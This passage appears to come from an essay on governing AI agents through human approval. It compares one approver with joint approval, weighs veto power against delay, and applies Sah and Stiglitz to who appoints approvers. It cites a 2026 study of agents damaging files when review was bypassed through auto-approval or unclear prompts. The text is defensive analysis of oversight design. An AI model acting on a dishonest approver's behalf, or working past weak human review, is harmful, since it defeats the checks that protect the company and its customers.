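The model treats bad approvals as honest mistakes, but an approver may also want to misuse the system. Someone who tries this in an ordinary company usually needs other people to move the money, copy the files or delete the records, and any of them may refuse or tell somebody. If AI agents do all of this work, an approver with the last word may need no one's help, and the other approver could be the only person left who can say no.

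This is the main argument against any device that lets one person decide alone, even if that person rarely makes mistakes. In the table's last column, a dishonest head with a casting vote can get every bad request through, compared with 10% of them if both heads must approve. The argument is stronger for AI systems that give their controller more power. An agent that restarts servers gives its controller little power outside the company, whereas one that can read everybody's messages or change everyone's access gives a great deal.

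Formal joint approval also achieves little if one approver chooses the other. Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of filling two posts when competent people are more likely to choose competent successors. If the senior of the two holders chooses both successors, the posts are more likely to go to two competent people or two incompetent ones than if each holder chooses their own successor. Suppose a competent person picks a competent successor 90% of the time and an incompetent person does so 60% of the time. In the long run, both holders would be incompetent 3.1% of the time under the first method and 2.0% under the second. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that a risk-averse society would prefer the second method if average results were equal. The same reasoning probably applies to honesty, which would be a reason for different people to appoint the two approvers.

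But slow approval also does harm, which can undermine the protection. In the model, requiring both heads to agree means refusing 91 good requests a day. Some of those would have closed security holes or restored a service that customers needed. A head of safety who can veto everything could also use that power to win arguments unrelated to safety, or to avoid blame.

People who receive too many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving AI agents and files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the action went through on automatic approval, a mode some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough. If two busy heads approved requests without reading them, the agent would be unsupervised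 despite the joint approval rule, and the company would be safer with one careful approver.

Both arguments can be right because they apply to different requests. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more thorough review against the resources it takes, and here both vary widely between requests. If only five of the 500 daily requests are hard to reverse or would give somebody new power over the system, the heads will tie on about one of those five a day. They can spend an hour on it and refuse if they still disagree. For the other 495, an hour's delay would usually not be worthwhile, and rules or a neutral could settle the ties.

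Keeping the five on the right list is the hard part. An approver who wants more power has a reason to reclassify a request as routine, or to change who appoints the neutrals, and would not need to win any individual dispute after that. Changes to the lists, the appointments, the agent's permissions and the records of past votes should therefore need both heads' consent, with no casting vote or tie-breaker. A deadlock over such a change would leave the old rules in place, even if they are bad. The company's board could still replace them, but it would have to do so openly and without using the agent.
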